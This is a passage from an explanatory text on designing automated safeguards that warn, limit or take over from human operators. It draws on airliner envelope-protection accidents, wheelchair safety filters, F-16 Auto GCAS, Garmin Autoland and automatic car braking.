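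The steep approach may also have made it harder to notice that the gear was up. A pilot who knows he is descending too fast expects ground-proximity warnings and may dismiss a configuration warning along with them.

Other people could have made up for the failed warnings. The first officer did not challenge the captain. The airline analysed less than 5% of its flight data, so it had little chance of spotting the captain's habit. The controllers did not tell the crew that the aircraft had scraped along the runway on its engines.

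### Choosing between a warning, a delay, a confirmation and extra force

Whether the AI should warn the operator, delay the command or ask for confirmation depends on how much time there is, whether the operator can correct the command before harm occurs or undo the harm afterwards, and how often the command is legitimate.

| Time before harm | Can the operator still put it right? | How often is the command legitimate? | Response |
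|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the operator's reaction time | No | Any | None of these; use a limit or takeover |
| A few seconds | Only by acting at once | Often | Extra force on the control |
| Longer | Yes | Any | Warning, repeated until the operator responds |
| Longer, and waiting is safe | No | Often | Short delay |
| Longer, and waiting is safe | No | Rarely | Confirmation |

If waiting is unsafe, the machine should warn the operator without delaying the command, unless the evidence is strong enough to justify limiting the command or taking over.

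A car should repeat its warning about an unfastened seat belt, since the driver can fasten it at any time before a crash. If a passenger tries to open a door as a lorry passes, the car should hold it shut for two seconds. People nearly always have a good reason to open a door, and this delay does them little harm unless they are escaping a fire.

Confirmations work badly for common commands because people learn to accept them without reading. Suppose an operator gives 1,000 commands, of which 10 are mistakes. If the machine asks for confirmation of every command and the operator reads only 20% of the prompts, the operator catches about two mistakes. If it asks about only the 50 most unusual commands, which include eight of the mistakes, and the operator reads 80% of the prompts, the operator catches about six. The prompt should name the consequence, because "Start with the guard open?" is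 harder to accept by reflex than "Are you sure?"

Resistance in a control can act faster than a prompt because the operator's hand or foot is already there to feel it. Some aircraft control columns resist the pilot this way. But pushing through resistance doesn't reliably show that the operator means the command. Yahoodik and colleagues describe a speed limiter that the driver can override by holding the accelerator down for two seconds. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may do the same. New York's separate button is safer in this respect because someone trying to brake is unlikely to press it.

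On Flight 8303, a confirmation might have worked better than the later alarms. Pilots rarely have a reason to raise the landing gear while descending to land, and when this crew did so, they still had about a minute or more before touchdown. A prompt at that moment, such as "Landing gear up for landing?", would have concerned one specific action. The prompt should not appear when the aircraft is climbing away from an abandoned landing, because the crew then needs to raise the gear without delay.

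## Limiting how far a command can go

An operator can ignore a warning or click through a confirmation. A limit still works, because the machine carries out only part of the command whether or not the operator has noticed the danger. Some of the most disputed limits are on airliners, and accident investigators have studied several of them in detail.

Many of these limits concern the angle of attack. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift, but beyond that point the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing stalls.

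### How Airbus and Boeing limit the pilot

Airbus pilots normally fly in a mode called normal law. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that in this mode the pilot uses the sidestick to request a load factor, which is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight and is 1 g in level flight. A centred stick corresponds to 1 g, and the requested load factor grows in proportion to the stick's movement at any speed. Computers then move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, as far as necessary to produce that load factor, so the stick doesn't directly set their position.

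This lets the computers cap the request, usually at 2.5 g, which the pilot reaches by pulling the stick all the way back. If the scale is linear, pulling it halfway back requests 1.75 g. Normal law also keeps the nose between 30° up and 15° down, and limits the bank angle to 67°. A level turn at 67° takes about 2.6 g, so the bank limit roughly matches the load limit.

When the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stick position commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. On an A320 with full flap, a centred stick then commands 12° and a stick held fully back commands 15°. As long as the sensors are right, the pilot can pull as hard as possible without stalling. Airbus says that normal law's protections remain after any single failure but may be lost after several.

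The Boeing 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can override their limits. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, calls this "envelope protection", as opposed to "envelope limiting". If the pilot rolls past a set bank angle, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can roll further by pushing harder. Near a stall, the control column becomes much heavier. The pilot can't trim that force away and has to keep pulling to fly any slower. The pilot can also disconnect the flight computers with a switch on the overhead panel.

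### The best argument for each design

Aviation Today reports a debate between Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, and John Lauber, head of an Airbus safety office. Rogers points out that an airliner's structure has a 50% margin above 2.5 g, so it should survive about 3.8 g. He argues that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use that margin, because the crash would do more damage than the overload. He proposes a sidestick switch that would add half a g with each of two presses.

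Lauber's best argument is that a hard limit helps pilots use more of the aircraft's performance. A pilot who sees the mountain can pull the stick fully back at once, without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft, while the computers add full thrust and retract the speed brakes. Few airline pilots have experienced close to 2.5 g in training. Lauber also says there are no data on which to base training for an override button.

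Suppose an aircraft is descending at 15° at 240 knots. By a rough calculation, levelling off takes about 35 metres of height at a steady 2.5 g and about 21 metres at 3.5 g. The 14 metres saved could be enough to clear a ridge. But the aircraft loses 32 metres every second before the pull begins, so a pilot who hesitates for half a second loses 16 metres. Rogers's switch would help a pilot who used it immediately, and Lauber's limit would help one who would otherwise have pulled too cautiously.

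The extra g is also available only at high speed. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of its speed, so a wing that stalls at 120 knots in level flight can produce 4 g at 240 knots but only about 1.6 g at 150. At 150 knots the aircraft would stall before it reached 2.5 g, so a switch that raised the load limit would have no effect.

The load limit and the stall limit should therefore be treated differently. A pilot might have good reason to exceed 2.5 g, because the aircraft then climbs away more sharply, though it may bend. Exceeding the stall angle reduces lift, which is almost never useful to an airline pilot. That makes a good case for a hard stall limit, provided the aircraft can measure the angle reliably, and for letting pilots exceed the load limit in an emergency.

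### China Airlines Flight 006

Pilots who share Rogers's view cite a flight on which the crew pulled far more than 2.5 g and survived. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot turned the control wheel left to hold the wings level until it reached its maximum deflection of 22.9°. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder, and the captain, who was concentrating on the falling airspeed, didn't use it either. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had banked 64° to the right.

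The aircraft rolled onto its back, and its nose dropped to nearly 70° below the horizon. The pilots were in cloud and didn't believe their attitude instruments, which were working. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and he levelled off at 9,500 feet. Loads that peaked at 4.8 g and later 5.1 g bent the wings slightly and tore off large parts of the horizontal tail, but the crew landed at San Francisco with two serious injuries among the 274 people on board.

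This shows that an airliner can sometimes survive twice its usual design load, but not that the crew needed to exceed that load. The load peaked at about 30,600 and 19,100 feet, well above the sea. Even at 500 knots, pulling out of a 68° dive at a steady 2.5 g with the wings level would take only about 8,000 feet.

The pull may even have made things worse. The captain recalled pulling back until the speed fell to between 80 and 100 knots, and the recorder showed speeds as low as 54, although the aircraft's normal stall speed was about 155. The NTSB concluded that he was disoriented and that his actions had most probably aggravated the upset. A hard limit on the angle of attack might have helped him, while extra g was of little use to him because he was disoriented.

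Lauber argues that an Airbus would have avoided the upset, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. That is plausible, but an aircraft with soft limits can have such a feature too. The 777 also applies rudder automatically, which the China Airlines captain failed to do, when the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10%. The accident is better evidence for preventing upsets early than for either kind of limit.

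### Iberia Flight 1456

A hard limit can also block a pilot's correct command even when every sensor is working. On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind. The Spanish investigator CIAIAC's report, *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), describes how an updraft, a downdraft and another updraft hit the aircraft below 200 feet. Both pilots pulled back to flare (raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent), but the nose did not come up.

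The stall protection had engaged, although the angle of attack never exceeded 10° and the threshold was 12°. The software didn't wait for the wing to reach the threshold. It estimated where the angle was heading and engaged when:

*α* + *f* × (rate of change of *α*) > 12.0°

Here *α* is the current angle of attack, and *f* is 0 when the stick is less than 5° back, rises evenly from 5° to 10°, and stays at 1 beyond 10°. When *f* is 1, the software in effect estimates the angle of attack one second ahead.

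Suppose the angle is 9° and a gust is increasing it by 4° per second:

| Stick position | *f* | Estimated angle | Does the protection engage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° back | 0 | 9° | No |
| 7.5° back | 0.5 | 11° | No |
| 10° back or more | 1 | 13° | Yes |

In the last row the wing is still 3° below the threshold. The estimate would be reasonable if the angle kept rising for another second, as it might during a violent pull by the pilot, which is the situation Airbus had added the term for. But a gust can raise the angle quickly and then pass.

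The two pilots also made the estimate worse without realising it. Airbus sidesticks move independently, and the computers add their inputs. If each pilot pulls back 6°, either input alone gives an *f* of 0.2 and an estimated angle of 9.8°. Together they count as 12°, which gives an *f* of 1 and an estimate of 13°. CIAIAC thought the protection would probably not have engaged if only one pilot had pulled. On the 777, a mechanical link between the columns prevents conflicting inputs.

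Once the protection had engaged, the stick set a target angle of attack instead of a target load factor. The software also included a damping term meant to stop phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed and back. The term lowered the nose whenever the aircraft was slowing down. Near the runway, a change in the wind cut the airspeed by several knots. The computers could have treated this slowing as part of a phugoid. If so, they lowered the nose just as the pilots were trying to raise it.

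A phugoid at that speed takes about half a minute, so the term had nothing to damp in the last few seconds before touchdown.

A pilot had to push the stick forward to turn the protection off. Hardly anyone would do that while falling towards a runway, so the protection stayed on until the wheels touched. The captain selected full thrust below 50 feet, too late to stop the descent. The aircraft hit the runway at about 6 metres per second, with a peak load of 4.75 g. The nose gear collapsed and the airframe was beyond economic repair. One passenger was seriously injured and 24 people had minor injuries, apparently all during the evacuation.

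The manufacturer reproduced the accident in a simulator using the recorded stick movements and the estimated wind. It could not do so with older software that lacked the anticipation term. The difference is strong evidence that the term caused the protection to engage.

Airbus first told crews to land with less flap and more speed in gusty conditions. At the smaller flap setting the threshold was 14.5°, so the 13° estimate in the table would not have crossed it. New software then removed the anticipation term from the A320. It also made the protection switch off below 200 feet without a forward push if the pilot was pulling only moderately and the angle was at least 2° below the threshold. Airlines had to install the change by December 2002. Flight International reported that this was the second correction to the protection. In 1999, the protection had also prevented a gentle flare on an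 A320 landing in Canada.

A soft limit might have let the Bilbao pilots flare by pulling harder, but it would also have let a pilot in a real stall pull harder, as the Colgan captain did. Correcting the trigger removed the fault and kept the protection.

### US Airways Flight 1549

The same kind of protection affected the landing on the Hudson River on 15 January 2009. An A320 lost nearly all thrust after geese entered both engines, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the water. All 155 people on board survived. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214, US Airways Flight 1549, N106US* explains that the aircraft slowed below its normal approach speed during the descent, which activated the angle-of-attack protection. When the captain pulled back to flare, the protection limited the aircraft's response.

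By the last two seconds the stick was fully back, but the nose didn't rise further. The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° below the maximum the protection should have allowed. Airbus's simulation indicated that the computers had weakened the captain's pull during the last 50 feet. The damping term, which Airbus had kept after Bilbao, was again the reason.

The aircraft hit the water descending at 13 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 that engineers had assumed when certifying it for ditching. The impact broke open the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin.

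The protection does not account for all of this. According to the investigators' conclusions in FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, the captain's difficulty in holding his intended airspeed led to high angles of attack, which contributed to the difficult flare, the fast descent and the damage. The investigators attribute that difficulty partly to stress and an overwhelming workload. They also credit him with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. This kept the aircraft in normal law, which protects against stalling.

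The protection let an overloaded pilot pull fully back without stalling, but it also withheld some of the lift he was asking for. Nobody has shown whether he would have landed more gently without it, and he could have stalled above the river. An aircraft that kept the stall limit but dropped the damping term near the surface would probably have done better than either the one he flew or one with no protection.

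The investigators didn't ask for that change. In its *Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asked the FAA to require Airbus operators to teach pilots how the protection can affect the aircraft's response, which Airbus's training had not covered. Pilots should know this, but it would have helped little in those last seconds, because a pilot who knows that the computers may soften the flare still can't stop them. The best response is to approach faster, which is hard without engines.

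### What the accident figures show

Two accidents can show how a limit fails, but not whether limits save more people than they harm. Airbus says loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because newer aircraft also have better displays and more reliable systems. Their crews may have had better training, and the airlines that can afford new aircraft may be safer in other ways. Suppose an older generation had 100 loss-of-control accidents and the newer one had 11 over the same number of flights. If other improvements would have cut the 100 to 50, envelope protection accounts for the fall from 50 to 11, or 78%. If they would have cut it to 20, protection accounts for a 45% fall. Either would be a large benefit, but we can't tell from the raw figure which is closer to the truth.

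The figure also leaves out some of the harm. Investigators would probably classify the Bilbao accident as a hard landing and the Hudson accident as a loss of engine power, so neither would count against envelope protection in a table of loss-of-control accidents.

The figure supports having some protection, but it doesn't favour hard limits over soft ones, because Airbus's own examples of aircraft with envelope protection include the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits. A fair test would compare hard-limit and soft-limit aircraft of the same age, flown by similar airlines on similar routes. Even this comparison might not settle the question, because fatal accidents in such aircraft are so rare. The choice between hard and soft limits therefore has to rest mostly on how each works.

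### Limits that change with the aircraft

A limit can also be wrong because the aircraft has changed. Ice on a wing makes it stall at a smaller angle of attack, but the fixed limits in today's airliners don't allow for this. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016) describes software that estimates in flight how much lift the wing can still produce, then recalculates the limits on speed, load and bank angle.

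In a level turn, part of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways, so the wing needs more lift to support the weight. If thrust provides none of the support, the largest possible bank angle is:

*φ* = arccos(weight / maximum lift)

An aircraft flying 20% faster than its stall speed can produce 1.44 times its weight in lift, so it can bank up to about 46°. If ice takes away a fifth of that lift, the aircraft can bank only to about 30°. A pilot who banks at 40° in these conditions will stall or lose height, even though 40° is well inside the normal 67° limit.

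Lombaerts and colleagues use the estimated envelope to restrict the pilot's commands, and can also pass it to the pilot as forces on the stick. The pilot then feels a limit approaching before the computers enforce it, which combines elements of Boeing's and Airbus's methods. Airline crews tried the system in a simulator on difficult approaches and landings, and the researchers report that it gave them significant support. The estimate could still be wrong, and if the software overestimates the effect of the ice, it will block manoeuvres that the aircraft could perform safely.

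### Safety filters

Engineers in robotics and control theory have a general form of this idea, called a safety filter. It compares the operator's command with the commands that would keep the machine safe, and chooses the closest safe one. If *u* is the command the machine carries out and *u*₀ is the operator's, the filter chooses *u* to:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖²,  subject to *u* keeping the machine safe

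If *u*₀ is already safe, the machine carries it out unchanged.

One common way to write the safety condition is with a control barrier function. This is a quantity *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe range. The filter lets *h* shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

For a powered wheelchair driving towards the top of a staircase, *h* can be the chair's distance *d* from the edge. Driving towards the edge at speed *v* reduces *d* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *kd*. If *k* is 0.5 per second, the chair's speed in metres per second can be at most half its distance from the edge in metres.

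| Distance from the edge | Speed the user requests | Speed the chair allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

If the user holds the joystick forward from 2 metres away, the chair takes 3.2 seconds to get within 0.4 metres of the edge and another 2.8 seconds to get within 0.1 metres. In theory it never reaches the edge. The user feels a gradual slowdown instead of a sudden stop, and can back away at full speed at any time. At Bilbao, by contrast, crossing a threshold changed what the stick did, and the pilots had to push it forward to change it back.

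If the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the chair will still be moving at 0.05 m/s when its front wheels reach the edge, and it will roll over the edge. The designer can allow for such errors by subtracting a margin from the measured distance. With a margin of 30 centimetres, the speed allowed at 0.4 metres falls from 0.2 to 0.05 m/s.

The designer also has to decide what "closest" means. Suppose the chair is 0.4 metres from the edge and the user asks to move diagonally, at 0.7 m/s towards the edge and 0.7 m/s along it. Mathematically, the closest safe command cuts the speed towards the edge to 0.2 m/s and keeps the speed along it at 0.7 m/s. But this turns the chair away from the direction the user chose, perhaps into a wall. Cutting both speeds to 0.2 m/s changes the command more but keeps the chair on the user's chosen path. For someone aiming at a narrow doorway, the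 slower straight path is probably better.

### When no safe command exists

A filter can choose a safe command only if there is one. Suppose someone pushes the wheelchair, and it is moving at 1.5 m/s 0.4 metres from the edge. If its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², it needs 0.56 metres to stop, so even with full braking it will reach the edge at about 0.8 m/s.

The equation has no solution here. Software that wasn't designed for this might freeze, repeat its last command or pass the user's command through. A common remedy is to let the filter break the safety condition but penalize it heavily for doing so, which keeps the violation as small as possible. For the chair, that means braking as hard as it can. If there is a wall to one side, turning into it may be better still, but only if the software can estimate the harm from each collision.

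It is better to avoid such situations by treating a state as safe only if the machine will still have a safe command at the next step. At 1.5 m/s, the half-distance rule requires the chair to slow at 0.75 m/s², which its brakes can easily do. On a wet ramp where the brakes can slow it at only 0.5 m/s², the chair would have to start slowing earlier.

Sometimes a machine can't satisfy all its limits. An aircraft heading for a mountain may have to exceed its load limit to avoid hitting the ground. The designer should rank the limits in advance so that the aircraft risks damage rather than a collision. Rogers argues for an override on these grounds. If the aircraft can detect the mountain reliably, the software could relax the load limit itself without waiting for a startled pilot to press a switch.

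The ranking doesn't cover a danger that the filter leaves out. At Bilbao, the protection was designed to prevent a stall but didn't account for how fast the aircraft was nearing the runway. The wing had at least 5° left before its maximum angle, so there was probably room for a safe flare. A filter that considered both dangers could have used some of that room.

### What a limit means to the person in the wheelchair

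An airline pilot works under limits for a few hours at a time, but someone who uses a powered wheelchair may live with its limits all day. People who can walk don't have a device that slows them down near stairs. Disability advocates use the phrase "dignity of risk" for the right to take ordinary risks that others take without asking permission. On that view, a person's disability is not by itself a reason to protect them from choices that everyone else may make.

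A limit can give users more freedom or less, depending on what they could do without it. Someone with a tremor or poor eyesight may welcome a filter that lets them cross a landing alone, when they would otherwise need a companion. An experienced driver with full control of the joystick may find the same filter insulting, especially if somebody else switched it on.

How much the limit inconveniences the user also depends on the details. Suppose the user drives towards the stairs from 3 metres away and turns into a lift when the chair is half a metre from the edge. This takes 1.7 seconds at a steady 1.5 m/s and 3.6 seconds under the half-distance rule. Few people would mind two extra seconds. With the 30-centimetre margin it takes 5.2 seconds, which is more annoying but still bearable. But if the user has to come within 30 centimetres of the edge to enter the lift, the chair will never get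 there, so a small change in the margin can block the user instead of just delaying them.

Designers should therefore test the filter where people live and ask users which routes it blocks. The chair should tell the user why it is slowing, because an unexplained slowdown feels like a fault. A competent user should also be able to choose how early the slowdown begins, or reduce the margin for a landing they know well.

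Hardly anyone means to drive an ordinary wheelchair down a staircase, so a firm stop at the top step takes away very little that the user wants, and much less than a strict speed limit across the whole landing could. But if the chair mistakes a ramp or a dark carpet for a drop, the stop will block a safe route, and the user will need some way to get past it.

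## Taking control from the operator and giving it back

A wheelchair that slows down near a staircase still goes where its user steers it. Leaving the steering to the user works only while the user gives sensible commands. A fighter pilot who faints in a dive can't give any commands, so the aircraft has to fly itself for a few seconds and then return control to the pilot, who may not know what happened.

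### How an F-16 pulls itself out of a dive

A hard turn in a fighter jet can drain the blood from the pilot's brain. The pilot is then unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). More than 600 US Air Force F-16s have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, that can act in that time. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes the sequence:

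1. The system predicts the aircraft's trajectory from its GPS position and altitude.
2. It compares that trajectory with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control and rolls the aircraft upright, so that pulling up will lift it away from the ground.
5. It pulls up at 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

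The strong pull lets the system wait longer before acting. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45° at 250 m/s. If we ignore the time it takes to roll upright, levelling off takes about 450 metres of height at 5 g and about 1,640 metres at 2 g. The aircraft loses 177 metres of height every second, so a system that pulls at 5 g can leave the pilot in control for almost seven seconds longer than one that pulls at 2 g.

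### Why preventing the crash comes last

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without the system stepping in. It should act only when a crash is otherwise coming.
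3. **Prevent collisions.**

This order makes sense even for a system that exists to prevent collisions, because if the system does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it, whereas a wrong manoeuvre can cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. For example, if the sensors are wrong about which way up the aircraft is, "pulling up" could mean flying into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that the system should switch itself off when it can't verify the aircraft's attitude.

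Avoiding interference ranks second because pilots turn off systems that bother them. If a system would prevent 98% of crashes but 30% of pilots disable it out of annoyance, it prevents about 69% overall. A system that intervenes less readily and would prevent only 90% does better if every pilot leaves it on.

The F-16's pilot can also override Auto GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. An override is necessary because the map or the GPS position could be wrong. But the override should be a switch separate from the stick, because an unconscious pilot may slump against the stick and a disoriented one may push it the wrong way. The system can safely let the pilot pull harder in the same direction as the recovery, though.

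### How many pilots it has saved

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country fainted in an F-16 on a training flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shapiro reports that the student was in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, kept radioing "recover". By Shapiro's account, the student was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled itself upright and climbed. The student woke during the recovery and added to it by pulling harder.

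Official counts of such saves differ, probably because the lower ones are older. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The latest dated count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist.

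Even the lowest of these counts exceeds the 10 lives that the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. These counts involve some guesswork, since a few of the pilots might have recovered by themselves, but a pilot who had fainted seconds from the ground almost certainly would not have.

In tests before it entered service, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is very likely below about 0.2%.

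F-16s have still crashed into the ground since 2014. On 4 April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team fainted while pulling out of inverted flight. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that he was completely incapacitated for about five seconds and began to move the controls again only about one second before the impact that killed him. On 8 December 2020, another F-16 crashed at night in Michigan, killing its pilot. He had lost GPS satellite data shortly after takeoff and decided to realign his navigation system in flight, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*.

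The two crashes are a reason to doubt the FAA VAIL Project's claim that F-16s have had no such accidents since the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. Neither crash alone shows that the system malfunctioned, since an aircraft may not have it, the pilot may have switched it off, or the system may lack the GPS data it needs. An Air Force Research Laboratory expert made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, calling the problem "essentially solved" for Block 40/50 F-16s.

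Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, which until now have only warned the pilot about terrain.

### Moving the system to light aircraft

Light aircraft can't copy the F-16's manoeuvre, because they climb slowly and their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. But they can turn tightly. At a 45° bank, an aircraft flying at 50 m/s has a turning radius of about 255 metres, compared with more than 6 kilometres at 250 m/s. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives slower aircraft at least three escape routes: a climb straight ahead, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

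*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA, tested a civil version of Auto GCAS on 53 flights. The system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

A much larger study, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), found a serious problem with needless interventions. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when the researchers ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports.

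Those recordings cover about 3,000 flying hours. LeClair and colleagues give a rate of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in US general aviation, which is civil flying other than scheduled airlines. At that rate, 3,000 hours would include about 0.03 fatal accidents of any kind, compared with at least 2,400 flights with a needless takeover. Pilots would switch such a system off. Some of the false activations came from errors in the recorded altitudes, so the system might do better in a real aircraft. Others came from ordinary flying, such as practice emergency landings and touch-and-goes, in which the pilot lands and immediately takes off again. The system needs to recognise that a descent towards a runway is usually intentional.

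LeClair and colleagues would also keep the collision system separate from the autopilot that carries out its commands. The autopilot moves the controls only at its normal rates, so a faulty command can't slam them to their limits. The pilot must be able to immediately disconnect the system and fly manually.

Relying too much on the autopilot and losing practice in flying by hand can also contribute to crashes into terrain, according to a US safety committee's warning reported in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026). A system that intervenes only at the last second gives pilots little to rely on during normal flight, but it will return control to pilots whose skills may have faded.

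### The first real use of Garmin Autoland

Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for seconds, while Garmin's Emergency Autoland can control one for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start Autoland with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start by itself. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time. The Air Current reports that a King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. An automatic descent began, and Autoland engaged, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

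The pilots were conscious throughout. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they put on their oxygen masks at once and chose to leave Autoland engaged because the situation was complex and unpredictable. The company said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong. It also pointed out that a pilot in command may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

Some pilots praised the decision and others condemned it. The critics have a good technical argument, because Garmin and the FAA assumed in their safety case that the crew could no longer fly. Airliner systems must be reliable enough that a catastrophic failure is expected no more than once in a billion flight hours. Garmin met a lower standard, on the grounds that an aircraft without a working pilot will probably crash anyway. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation.

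Whether Autoland is safer than the crew depends heavily on the crew's condition. To use invented figures, suppose Autoland crashes on 1 landing in 500. For a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed, that is much safer than having no pilot. If two healthy pilots would crash only once in 5,000 such emergencies, leaving Autoland on makes a crash ten times as likely. But if lack of oxygen has raised their risk to 1 in 100, Autoland is five times safer. Lack of oxygen can also impair pilots' ability to judge their own condition, which is a good reason not to cancel Autoland straight away.

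The case for keeping Autoland on all the way to the runway is weaker. Autoland can't abandon a landing and try again, and the flight manual doesn't tell pilots this. One of the pilots said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. Garmin designed the controls for frightened passengers and tried to keep their hands away from the button that disconnects the autopilot. Pilots who supervise the system need more information and control than this design gives them.

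The Air Current points out that they would probably also have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had the information to supervise Autoland properly. Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA said it was investigating.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but the Colorado landing was still its only recorded real-world activation, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use. Garmin's years of flight tests are much better evidence.

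### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking is the takeover most people are likely to experience. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, reported in 2025 that the technology reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% for 2015 to 2017 models to 52% for 2021 to 2023 models. The technology reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

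The same systems sometimes brake when nothing is in the way, which drivers call phantom braking. In 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into nearly 3 million Honda cars after drivers complained of this. The main danger is being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the first brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² for no reason. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they need a gap of 45 metres to avoid a crash. If the first car detects its mistake and releases the brakes after one second, 12 metres is enough. The system should therefore keep checking whether the obstacle is real while it brakes.

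NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking includes two tests for false alarms. The car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars. A system could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow or an overhead sign.

Drivers can usually override automatic emergency braking. The United Nations rule for cars, Regulation No. 152, allows them to interrupt it with an action that shows they are aware of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator. This helps a driver trying to get off a railway crossing, but a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake will do the same thing.

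The situation can help the car tell them apart. At motorway speed, a driver who steers towards a clear lane while accelerating is probably trying to get past the obstacle, and the car should let them. If a parked car faces a wall and the driver suddenly floors the accelerator, the car should hold the brakes until the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. A driver trying to get off a railway crossing could release and press the pedal in about a second, but someone who hit the accelerator while trying to brake would be unlikely to do so.

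### When the driver does not respond

A driver who does not respond to two prompts to press a button may well be asleep or ill. Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves within a lane for long periods, requires the car to stop with its hazard lights on if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car normally waits at least ten seconds after the request and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

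A car stopped in a motorway lane is a serious hazard, even though stopping seems cautious. Suppose that at night another driver, travelling at 30 m/s, first notices the car from 60 metres away. That driver covers 45 metres before braking and hits the car at about 26 m/s (92 km/h). If the car were still moving at 15 m/s, the gap would shrink by only about 37 metres before the driver behind slowed to the same speed, and they would not collide.

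The danger also lasts until somebody moves the car or closes the lane. If a stationary car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and police take 15 minutes to arrive, the total risk is about 1.5%. If the car could instead reach a lay-by in two minutes at reduced speed, driving there would be safer as long as the risk of crashing was below about 0.75% a minute. A car that can still detect its lane and the traffic around it can easily stay below that level. A lay-by also makes it easier for an ambulance to reach a driver who has had a heart attack.

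The car should stop in its lane only if it can't steer reliably or has nowhere better to stop nearby. Even then, it should slow down gradually with its hazard lights on, to give the drivers behind more time to react.

### Handing control back

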